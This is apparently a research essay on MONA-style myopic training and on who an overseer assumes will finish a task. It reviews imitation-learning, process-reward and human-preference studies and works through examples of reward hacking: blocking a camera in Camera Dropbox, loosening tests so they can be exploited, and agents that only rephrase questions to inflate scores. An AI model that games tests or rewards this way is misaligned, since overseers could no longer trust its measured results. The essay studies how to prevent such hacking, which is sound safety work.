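The absence of hacking in this run means very little because the agent had barely learned to do anything. The run lasted 1,536 steps, and an episode can last 50, so the agent may have seen only about 31 full-length episodes. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that uses all 50 moves without pushing in a box gets −0.5, so this one probably wandered around for most of its episodes. Hacking requires blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, and the agent rarely managed to push in even one.

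Heath acknowledges that if the agent were trained with learned approval for as long as the original team trained theirs, it might do the task properly or start hacking. The classifiers may also have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Comparing the learned-approval agent with an ordinary agent after the same 1,536 steps would be a useful check. If the ordinary agent hadn't started to hack by then, we could learn nothing about approval from the zero. Most of the reported results also come from a single run each, so some of the differences could be due to luck.

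Even a successful long run would not test MONA's main claim, which is that it works when the overseer can't recognize the hack. Heath's approval subtracts the predicted probability of hacking, and the classifier can learn to predict hacking only after somebody has recognized it in the recorded episodes.

### The missing comparison

Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval in their main experiments as a forecast that assumes the agent continues, but they didn't ask either of the two language-model raters for a forecast. They asked one about references to nationality and the other about the correctness of tests. The table lists the assumption about the rest of the task behind each kind of approval.

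| Approval | Assumed finisher | Role of the outcome | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test rater | Unspecified | None | Valid and correct tests |
| Loan monitor | Unspecified | None | Signs of nationality |
| Loan roll-out | Frozen model | Observed | Measured reward |
| Exact approval in Camera Dropbox | Ideal policy | Calculated in advance | True reward |
| Heath's classifiers | Whatever policy produced the example episodes | Predicted from those episodes | Intended behaviour minus hacking |

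None of these experiments has the same overseer forecast an action's value twice, once assuming that the overseer takes over and once assuming that the current agent continues. No later study appears to have made this comparison either. Heath proposes overseer and AI roll-outs for future work, but these would compare observed results, not forecasts.

A language-model overseer would make the comparison fairly easy to run. The team could give the overseer the same task, information and definition of a good result each time, and change only the sentence specifying who finishes the task. One group of agents would learn from the takeover forecasts and another from the current-agent forecasts. The overseer would need to see recent examples of the agent's work so that the current-agent forecasts could reflect changes in the agent. The task would also need to allow some plans that only the agent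 could finish. The loan task wouldn't work because the overseer can make a loan decision as easily as the agent can.

Existing tasks may also overstate how easily ordinary training finds hacks. Farquhar and colleagues built another language-model task, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways of coordinating, such as using an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they could pay. But they eventually settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA, probably because of problems with the training set-up, so the team could not learn from this task whether MONA prevents collusion.

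Lindner told Filan that realistic demonstrations were the main goal the project had not achieved. When it began, language-model agents were so bad at finding reasonable strategies on more complex tasks that reinforcement learning could not improve them. He thought it would be better to compare kinds of approval on a task where people want the best possible agent than on one designed for the comparison.

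Camera Dropbox could still provide a preliminary test that takes little compute, because the grid is small enough to calculate the exact value of any action under any continuation policy. A developer could calculate takeover forecasts from a clumsy policy that pushes in one box without blocking the camera, and current-agent forecasts from the agent itself after each round of training. If the current-agent forecasts count measured reward, policy iteration should eventually teach the agent to block the camera, even with a one-step horizon. The takeover forecasts should give it no incentive to do so.

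## Experiments that vary who finishes the task

Nobody seems to have compared two forecasts by the same overseer, but researchers outside AI safety have compared roll-outs that differ in who finishes the task. They did this first in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert, and later with language models that solve mathematics problems.

### Letting the expert finish

The simplest kind of imitation trains a program to choose what the expert would choose, and counts every disagreement as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, explain how this can fail for a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A program that drives off the cliff immediately therefore agrees with the expert almost all the time.

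The method *AggreVaTe* (Aggregate Values to Imitate) scores an action by what the expert can still achieve after it. The learner performs the task up to a random moment, then tries an action. The expert takes over and finishes, and the algorithm records the total cost from that action onwards. After many runs, the learner trains on all the records so far to choose actions with low recorded costs. The next round starts from situations the improved learner reaches.

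This method trains the agent myopically, scoring each action by the cost measured in a roll-out where the expert takes over and finishes the task. Ross and Bagnell also let the expert supply that cost directly, which would make it a forecast.

They prove that after enough rounds

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T × ε

T is the number of steps, and ε is the average amount per step by which the best policy the learner can represent falls short of always taking the lowest-scoring action. If the learner can represent any policy, ε is zero and the learner does at least as well as the expert, as the policy improvement theorem implies. A real learner can represent only some policies, and the resulting shortfalls add up over the task.

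Ross and Bagnell's example of a large ε has two roads to the same goal. The short one is narrow, with a cliff on either side, and the long one is safe. The expert can drive both, but the learner can't stay on the narrow road. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expert's cost is 2 on the short road and 5 on the long one, while the learner's cost is 6 on the long road and 100 if it crashes. A learner that chooses by the expert's costs takes the short road and eventually falls. An agent fails in the same way when it starts restructuring a program and only the overseer could finish the restructuring.

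In Ross and Bagnell's remedy, *No-Regret Policy Iteration*, the learner finishes the task from situations that another source, such as the expert, supplies. At the fork, the scores are now 100 and 6, so the learner takes the long road. But the method's guarantee compares the learner only with policies that visit roughly the same situations it practised in. An expert who always takes the short road supplies hardly any practice on the long one, so the guarantee is weak in this example.

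Ross and Bagnell also suggest training on the costs of earlier versions of the learner as well as the latest. This seems to conflict with the earlier worry about stale labels. They argue from theory, without testing it, that training only on the latest version can make the learner swing back and forth between policies, whereas older records keep each new policy reasonable in many situations. A developer using a current-agent continuation may therefore have to accept some bias in the scores to keep training steady.

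*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) allows the "expert" in AggreVaTe to be any policy, even a poor one, and treats the algorithm as one approximate step of policy iteration starting from that policy. If the expert is the agent's own initial policy, a frozen copy of the untrained agent finishes the task.

Roll-outs take a lot of effort because each score can require someone to carry out the rest of the task, whereas plain imitation gets a label at every step of a run. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest learning a reasonable policy by imitation first, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

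### The expert, the learner or a mixture

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, directly compared policies for finishing a task. Their programs build an answer through a series of choices, for example when working out the grammatical structure of a sentence from left to right. A *reference policy* serves as the expert, though it may be poor. Their algorithm, *LOLS* (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), tries every available action at a given point. For each action, it randomly picks one policy to complete the rest of the answer, choosing the reference with probability β and the current learner otherwise.

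| Finisher | What Chang and colleagues prove or argue |
|---|---|
| Reference | Works well if the reference is optimal. If not, the learner can miss a large gain from changing a single decision |
| Learner | Turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder, and ignores the reference |
| Random mixture | The learner either roughly matches the reference and can gain little from changing one decision, or does substantially better than the reference |

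These conclusions assume that the learner also takes the steps *before* the scored action. If the reference takes them instead, the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and Chang and colleagues prove that it can then fail badly no matter who finishes the task.

They call a policy *locally optimal* if no single change can improve it. They construct a small problem in which a poor reference finishes with a loss of 1 after action a and slightly more than 1 after action b, so the learner chooses a. But the learner would have continued much better than the reference after b, so switching that one decision would greatly reduce its loss. In the programming task, takeover forecasts likewise lead an agent to avoid restructuring a program, even though it could finish the restructured version itself.

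The guarantee for the mixture is

β(L − L_ref) + (1 − β) × Σ(L − L_t) ≤ Tδ

L is the learner's expected loss, L_ref is the reference's, and L_t is the lowest loss the learner could get by changing only its decision at step t. The sum runs over all T steps. If δ is small, the learner can't both be much worse than the reference and have large gains available from changing single decisions.

δ doesn't always shrink to zero with more data. For example, leaving loosened tests aside, a human might finish half the roll-outs and a skilled agent the other half. The standard fix scores 6 with either finisher, while restructuring scores 3 with the human and 9 with the agent, so both actions average 6. Choosing the better action for each finisher would raise the average to (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5.

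*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), which applies such methods to language models, raises the same objection to LOLS. Its simplest alternative uses the two finishers in sequence instead of mixing them. Training first scores actions by letting a separate "guide" policy finish the task, then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning. This sequence worked best of the methods compared, and it achieves what LOLS aimed for without requiring the two finishers to agree.

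Chang and colleagues tested all the combinations on parsing sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The optimal reference always leads to the best structure still reachable. The mediocre one chooses correctly when the right choice is obvious and arbitrarily otherwise, and the bad one always chooses arbitrarily. The table shows the percentage of words that the trained parser attached to the correct parent word when the learner took the earlier steps and β was 0.5.

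| Quality of the reference | Reference finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The last column should hardly depend on the reference, because the learner does everything there. The column's spread of 0.7 points is therefore a rough measure of the noise. By that standard, the reference and the mixture are tied in the top row, but the drop to 75.8 with a bad reference is far too large to be chance.

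The 89.4 is odd because a finisher that makes arbitrary choices has no information about grammar, yet using it half the time beat letting the learner finish every sentence. Random finishing may favour positions from which later mistakes do less damage, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Sometimes the finisher hardly matters. When a program labels each word's part of speech and the loss is the number of wrong labels, a fixed finisher makes the same later mistakes whatever the current label is, so all such finishers rank the current options identically. This is the case described earlier in which the real finisher outdoes the assumed one by the same amount after every action. The learner doesn't quite fit this case, presumably because its later labels depend on its earlier ones. It reached 94.10% accuracy when it finished the roll-outs itself and 95.61% when the optimal reference finished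 them.

In a third task, which sorted network traffic into five classes, the average cost was about 0.266 no matter who finished, provided the learner took the earlier steps. It was 1.670 when a bad reference took both the earlier and the later steps.

Chang and colleagues also prove that improving a policy one decision at a time can take a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The policy in their construction chooses actions based only on how many steps have passed. Policy iteration needs at most T rounds because each round corrects every decision in every state. A real agent falls somewhere between these extremes, so the T-round result may overstate how quickly an agent improves when forecasts assume the current agent will finish the task.

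### Provers for mathematics problems

A language model solving a mathematics problem also takes steps, usually one line at a time, and a computer can check the final answer. A *process reward model* scores each line, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution. Some developers have paid people to mark each line as correct or incorrect, which requires no assumption about who continues. Others have to choose who continues, because they score each line automatically by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often it gets the right answer.

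Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the finisher should be a different model from the one in training. They call it the *prover* policy, μ, and score each step by its *advantage*:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Q^μ is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after the step. V^μ is its chance before the step, averaged over the steps it might take itself. A positive advantage means the step made the prover more likely to succeed.

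Subtracting V^μ doesn't change the ranking of actions in the same state, since it lowers all their scores equally. It can change the ranking when a search compares steps from different partial solutions. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, one step starts from a promising position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a worse position and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q^μ keeps the first step and discards the second.

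A prover that always succeeds gives every step an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. One that always fails gives 0 − 0 = 0. To get provers in between, Setlur and colleagues use *best-of-K* policies, which write K solutions and submit a correct one if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, then best-of-K succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − Q)^K

Two invented problems each have a good and a poor next step. On the easier problem, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time after the good step and 10% after the poor one. On the harder problem, the rates are 2% and 0.5%.

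| Prover | Easier problem: good step, poor step | Gap | Harder problem: good step, poor step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30%, 10% | 20 points | 2%, 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Best of 4 | 76%, 34% | 42 points | 7.8%, 2.0% | 5.8 points |
| Best of 32 | 99.999%, 97% | 3 points | 48%, 15% | 33 points |

Best-of-32 is too strong to distinguish the steps on the easier problem, but it is the most informative of the three on the harder one. So a prover's usefulness depends on the problem as well as the agent.

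A very capable finisher can also teach the agent to do nothing useful. When Setlur and colleagues trained agents using Q^μ from strong provers, the agents learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so the score stayed high, but in real use the prover never took over. With exact scores, repeated rephrasing would eventually score lower because too little room would remain to write a solution. Until then, the scores for progress and delay differ so little that a small scoring error can hide the difference. The same could happen with an overseer who forecasts that they will take over and could easily do the whole task alone.

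Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the agent. The bound is higher when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the agent might take, and when the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts less with the agent's own chances of success after each one. Neither condition requires the prover to be better than the agent at solving problems.

The first test used a toy task in which a small network had to produce a sequence containing five hidden tokens in the right order. A parameter set the prover's strength, and the agent started at a strength of about 5. Provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover at 10, the agent reached perfect accuracy in 350 updates, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective.

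The main experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on a standard set of competition-style mathematics problems. The search experiments kept the models' weights fixed and used the scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. The reinforcement learning experiments used the scores to train the model.

| Model to improve | Method | Provers compared | Best prover |
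|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| 9B | Search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 27B |
| 27B | Search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| 2B | Reinforcement learning | 2B, 9B | 2B |
| 9B | Reinforcement learning | 2B, 9B | 2B |

Among best-of-K provers for the 2B model's search, best-of-4 did better than both best-of-2 and best-of-32.

Search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than generating many complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. It also used less computation, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to Setlur and colleagues' summary and 5 to 10 according to their detailed results. In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over training on outcomes alone, and matched that training's accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the data. The resulting models also solved some hard problems that the original model had failed to solve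 in 256 attempts.

The reinforcement learning results are more relevant to the choice of continuation. Both provers became weaker than the agent within a few updates, yet their scores kept helping. A finisher weaker than the agent can therefore still provide useful training scores, which counts in favour of frozen continuations. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help more, but they couldn't run that version, so the comparison between a frozen finisher and an updated one is still missing.

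Their training is only partly myopic. The effective score for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where π is the agent and α sets the weight of the prover's score. The Q^π term gives each step credit for the agent's own final result, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Only the prover's advantage belongs to a single step. The gains therefore show that a separate finisher can speed up ordinary training, but they don't show how well an agent would do with the prover's scores alone.

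### Fresh roll-outs and stored labels

The agent itself could also be the prover. *VinePPO*, a 2024 method that Setlur and colleagues discuss, has the current model finish the solution several times from each step and uses the results to compute that step's advantage. This is a current-agent continuation, and the scores don't become outdated because the roll-outs are new.

Setlur and colleagues argue that it adds little to training on outcomes. If μ is π, the effective score becomes

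Q^π + αA^π = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π

V^π is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update, and the agent learns what it would have learned from outcomes alone. Fresh roll-outs can still make the scores more accurate, because no reward model has to predict them. Setlur and colleagues' argument against using the agent as its own prover is based on their theory and the toy task, not on a direct comparison with VinePPO on mathematics problems.

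*Math-Shepherd*, another 2024 method, also scores a step by how often sampled completions reach the right answer, but it trains a process reward model on the results. The labels describe the model that wrote the completions, so if the agent later improves and the labels stay the same, the continuation is frozen, even if no one intended that. Setlur and colleagues say that in earlier work automatically labelled reward models improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

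These labels are also noisy. Setlur and colleagues used 20 completions to estimate each value. If the true success rate is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, half the gap between the good and poor steps in the easier problem above. A reward model can average out some of this noise over similar steps.

More completions don't make the label a measure of a step's correctness, though. After the poor step in the easier problem, best-of-32 still succeeds 97% of the time. If that step contains a mistake, the label barely reflects it, because the finisher usually recovers. Setlur and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since they want a score that helps the agent reach correct answers, and a model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way. An overseer who cares how the agent reached the answer would want the mistake to lower the score.

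### Adding the scores up

Developers sometimes treat step scores as ordinary rewards and train the agent to maximize their sum. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this works with A^μ but can fail with Q^μ.

The counterexample has two steps. The agent first goes left or right, for no reward. On the left, the better second action earns 1 and the worse earns 0. On the right, they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to go left and earn 1. The assumed finisher μ always takes the worse second action, so under μ going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2. μ itself goes left first, so V^μ is 0 at the start.

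| Plan, with the better second action | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q^μ goes right and loses 1/3. The sum counts the reward on the right twice, once as a prediction at the first step and again when it arrives. A^μ avoids this by subtracting what μ already expected. Jia and colleagues prove that in general

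expected sum of A^μ under policy π = expected return of π − expected return of μ

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so for any μ, the policy with the highest summed advantage is also the best policy for the original task. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that only some provers help. Jia and colleagues ask which policy is best after perfect optimization, while the choice of prover affects how quickly a limited amount of training finds that policy.

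The counterexample applies to summed scores, not to myopic training. At the first step, going left scores 0 and going right scores 1/2 under either Q^μ or A^μ, so a myopic agent goes right. It still beats μ, which earns nothing, but it misses the best plan because μ wouldn't have completed that plan after going left. A second round with the improved agent as the finisher would correct this, since going left would then score 1 and going right 2/3.

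Replacing Q^μ with A^μ therefore doesn't correct for a bad continuation in MONA. Summing the advantages does, but it also removes the protection a takeover continuation gives. Suppose that in the programming task the human would start with the standard fix and earn 6.

| Plan | First-step advantage | Second-step advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fix, then finish | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |
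| Loosen the tests, then exploit them | 4 − 6 = −2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 |
| Restructure, then finish well | 3 − 6 = −3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 3 |

Each sum is the measured reward minus 6. The first step towards the hack gets a negative score, as it should under a takeover forecast, but the later gain is larger, so an agent that maximizes the sum loosens the tests. Assuming that a human will finish the task therefore protects the overseer only if training stays myopic.

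### If the outcome check is faulty

In all these experiments, the researchers checked completed answers against known correct ones, so higher measured reward meant more of what they wanted, at least in the final answer. The results show which finisher teaches an agent most effectively under those conditions, but not what happens when the check rewards something undesirable.

The methods that teach best can then be the wrong ones. Apply the LOLS mixture to the whole programming task, with an honest human finishing with probability β and an agent that exploits loose tests finishing otherwise. Assume that this agent can also complete a restructured program. The measured-reward scores are

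- standard fix: 6
- restructuring: 3β + 9(1 − β) = 9 − 6β
- loosening the tests: 4β + 10(1 − β) = 10 − 6β

Loosening the tests always scores one point more than restructuring, so no mixture leads the agent to restructure. The agent applies the standard fix if β is above 2/3 and loosens the tests if it is below.

Setlur and colleagues' criterion for a good prover has a similar problem. With an honest human finisher, the standard fix, the loosened tests and the restructuring score 6, 4 and 3. With an equally skilled finisher who exploits loose tests, they score 6, 10 and 3. If the agent tries the three actions equally often, the variance of the scores is about 1.6 with the honest finisher and 8.2 with the exploiting one. The exploiting finisher therefore distinguishes the actions much more sharply, and its ranking also better matches the prospects of an agent that has learned the exploit. The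 exploiting finisher is the better prover by both conditions, but it teaches the agent to loosen the tests. Similarly, the frozen model's decisions in the loan experiment rewarded slanted summaries.

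## Studies of what human evaluators assume comes next

In the experiments described so far, a researcher or an algorithm decided who finished the task. People who score an agent's actions are often not told who will finish it, so they have to make their own assumption. Some research suggests that they judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, and other research suggests that they judge it against ideal behaviour.

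### Training a virtual dog

For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without entering any green cells. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 for punishment (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 for reward (praise and treats).

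The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog then did three runs. It behaved as described in the first two, but in the third every dog took the detour, so all participants scored the same first step in that run and only the dog's record differed.

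| Dog's record | Mean score | Median score | Expected if people compare with the dog's habits | Expected if people compare with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero | Negative |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

People tended to reward the bad dog and punish the other two for the same step. Scores for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other dogs, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report the number of participants, and individual scores varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

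They argue that such feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. This would explain why trainers praise a good action less once the agent does it regularly. If the agent always takes action a, V^π equals Q^π for that action, so its advantage is zero. It would also explain why trainers reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the agent usually does better.

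The fit isn't exact. An alright dog that takes its usual detour should score about zero, but it got the lowest mean score of the three. People seem to have penalized the dog for the detour even though it was no worse than its earlier behavior, which suggests that they also had the best route in mind.

### Comparing with habits and forecasting the future

The agent's policy appears twice in the advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). The first term is the value of the action if the agent then continues to behave as it does now. The second is a baseline, the value of the agent's usual behaviour from that state. Changing the dog's record could have affected either term. A participant may have praised the bad dog because its first step was better than usual, while imagining that it would do everything right from then on. A participant who expected the bad dog to keep its habits might have predicted that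 it would turn back into the green cells, and would have had less reason to praise the step.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own example has this ambiguity. Their agent acts optimally everywhere except in one state, where it picks the worst of three actions. The middle action gets a positive score at first, but a negative one once the agent has learned the best action. The agent acts optimally in all later steps in both cases, so only the baseline against which the action is compared has changed. Feedback can therefore depend on the agent's current behaviour even when the evaluator assumes that ideal behaviour will follow.

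The baseline never affects which action scores highest at a given moment, but it can cause errors in an algorithm that stores scores over time. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrate this with TAMER, an earlier method that predicts people's feedback and myopically chooses the action with the highest prediction. A trainer used many quick rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. That reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving forward, and the robot moved forward.

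Their alternative, *COACH* (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids this problem because it makes an action more likely after any positive feedback. In a demonstration with a co-author as the trainer, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to the video game Minecraft.

If a trainer's feedback equals Q^π, with or without a baseline subtracted, COACH is a form of policy gradient training and converges to a local optimum of the expected return. If people do forecast from the agent's current behaviour, training on their feedback would therefore bring back multi-step optimization, though toward the trainer's own idea of a good result. Trainers can only estimate that behaviour from what they have seen, and MacGlashan and colleagues leave for future work how far those estimates differ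 from the agent's actual policy.

### Choosing between two short drives

Developers often ask people to compare behaviour instead of scoring it. The evaluator sees two short stretches, called *segments*, and picks one. An algorithm then infers a reward function from many such choices. To do this it needs a *preference model*, which is a formula for how people choose. The usual formula gives each segment a score and sets

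probability of choosing segment 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two ways of calculating the score. Most earlier work used the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox and colleagues propose *regret*, which measures how far the segment departs from optimal behaviour. If chance plays no part in the task,

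regret = V*(start) − [rewards within the segment + V*(end)]

V* is the return if every later step goes as well as possible. A segment's score is its negative regret, so lower regret means a higher score. In tasks involving chance, Knox and colleagues instead add up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, so buying a bad lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if it wins.

Partial return ignores everything after the segment, while regret assumes an ideal continuation. Suppose a van is five moves from its destination. Arriving earns 50 points, and every other move loses 1. Two coins worth 1 point each lie in the opposite direction, and the van can collect each only once. The best return from the start is 50 − 4 = 46.

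| Two-move segment | Partial return | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the destination | −2 | 48 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |
| Drive away and collect both coins | 0 | 44 | 46 − (0 + 44) = 2 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose the coins 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the direct route 88% of the time.

In the programming task, the first step earns no reward, so all three first actions have a partial return of zero. People who judged by partial return would have no preference among them, so their choices would be as uninformative as the immediate reward is in plain myopic training.

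Knox and colleagues tested the models with a similar delivery task on a 10×10 grid. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, with rewards described as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or who preferred crashing into a sheep, the worst possible outcome. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

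The researchers measured fit by *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people actually made. A coin toss has a loss of 0.69, the partial-return model 0.62, and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% per recorded choice. The regret model fits better, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Part of its remaining loss comes from people who answered "same", since neither model can do better than a coin toss on those answers.

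People considered what would happen after the segment ended. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

### Whose driving did they imagine?

This doesn't show that people imagined an ideal driver. They had just driven the van, including on the map used for the comparisons, so they may have imagined taking over. On such a small map, a competent person's route is often close to the best one, so forecasts that assume a takeover would rank many segments the same way as forecasts that assume an ideal driver. The van also had no driving record, so participants couldn't base a current-agent forecast on its habits.

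In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a model that does not specify what future the evaluator imagines. Their *bootstrapped return* is the sum of the rewards within the segment plus V(end), the value the evaluator expects to follow, whether or not that expectation is correct.

They argue that an algorithm which assumes regret can misread people with mistaken beliefs. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers that the robot move left. An algorithm that correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, and assumes the person knows this too, infers that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge.

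A wrong assumption about who will finish the work can cause the same error. In the programming task, evaluators who imagine finishing the work themselves expect a value of 6 from the standard fix and 3 from restructuring, so they prefer the standard fix. An algorithm that assumes an ideal continuation would infer that these evaluators value even a well-finished restructured program at less than 6, although it is worth 9 to them.

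Marklund and Van Roy prove that an algorithm can recover people's goals despite their mistaken beliefs if it fits a reward function and V together. The proof assumes that people imagine the future in a consistent way and expect a segment's effects to fade eventually. Fitting V wouldn't reveal whom people imagined finishing the task, because a low value could reflect doubts about the finisher or the environment.

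### When an algorithm mistakes advice for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, A*, which measures how good an action is compared with the best one available, assuming an ideal continuation. A* is therefore closer to advice than to reward. By the overseer's valuation in the programming task, A* is −3 for the standard fix, −5 for loosening the tests and 0 for restructuring. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action restructures the program, which is correct if it can finish the work well.

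Jia and colleagues' proof about summed advantages implies that using these advantages as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning does no harm if they are exact. This holds for any discount factor, because the best action in every state scores 0 and no action scores higher.

But errors can be harmful. When people compare segments of equal length, adding 0.1 to the score of every step changes none of the predicted choices, so such a shift can't be detected from their choices. Yet an agent that adds up the scores might go round in circles forever to collect 0.1 per step. If the shift is negative, the agent may end the task as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues compared summing the scores with acting on them myopically in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better method could be correctly predicted from whether the agent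 could gain by going in circles. Myopic agents avoid the problem because adding the same number to every score doesn't change which action scores highest.

Knox and colleagues apply this to chatbots. The developers of ChatGPT and of DeepMind's Sparrow trained their models as if each reply were a complete task. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if human ratings are rewards, but it makes sense if they are optimal advantages. On that interpretation, ordinary chatbot training already combines myopic training with far-sighted scores, much as MONA does. But this requires raters to assume that the rest of the conversation will go ideally, and results from a delivery game are weak evidence that they do. If raters instead assume that the current chatbot will continue the conversation, the scores support only one round of policy improvement at a time.

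### Telling people what to assume

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether a developer can change how people judge segments. In one experiment, the screen showed each segment's partial return or regret. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised on 18 pairs of segments, 12 of them with feedback. In a third, the researchers changed only the wording of the question.

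People trained on partial return learned to choose the path with the higher "score so far", while people trained on regret learned to choose the path with the higher "biggest possible final score". The regret training therefore explicitly told people to assume an ideal continuation. The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended model better than a control group's did. A lower p-value means that chance is a less likely explanation.

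| What changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen shows the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Question wording | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
| Question wording, task with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

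The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage regret, the researchers asked which path "reflects better decision-making", but this hardly changed people's choices, perhaps because they already leaned towards regret without prompting. In the same-task experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, and the average was 6.3 out of 7 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the partial-return rule.

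Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training didn't carry over to a new task because it was tiring. In that experiment, people who had learned the regret rule found it harder to focus than those who had learned the partial-return rule, and were less confident that they could work out the quantity.

Wording can also have an unintended effect. In the task with chance, tunnels sent the van to random places. The researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping that people would value where the van ended up, including any luck. The question instead shifted their answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

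The p-values are weaker evidence than they appear, because the groups were small and the tests compare individual answers, even though one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the first question-wording experiment. In the same-task training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

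These results suggest that people can apply a stated assumption about what happens next if they are trained or shown the answer, but that changing the wording alone may have little effect. An overseer who reads "assume that a human takes over" at the top of a form may keep judging as before. However, none of the experiments told people who would finish the task. People may find a takeover instruction easier to follow, because imagining yourself finishing a task may be easier than calculating the best possible score.

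### Current behaviour or ideal behaviour

Differences in the task and the question could explain why the dog trainers' scores depended on current behaviour while choices in the delivery task fitted a model of ideal behaviour. The trainers knew the record of the dog they were teaching and scored one step at a time, so it was natural to compare each step with the dog's habits. In the delivery task, people compared two drives by a van with no history. If both drives start in the same place, as in most of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the baseline cancels out, so the choice can't reveal it.

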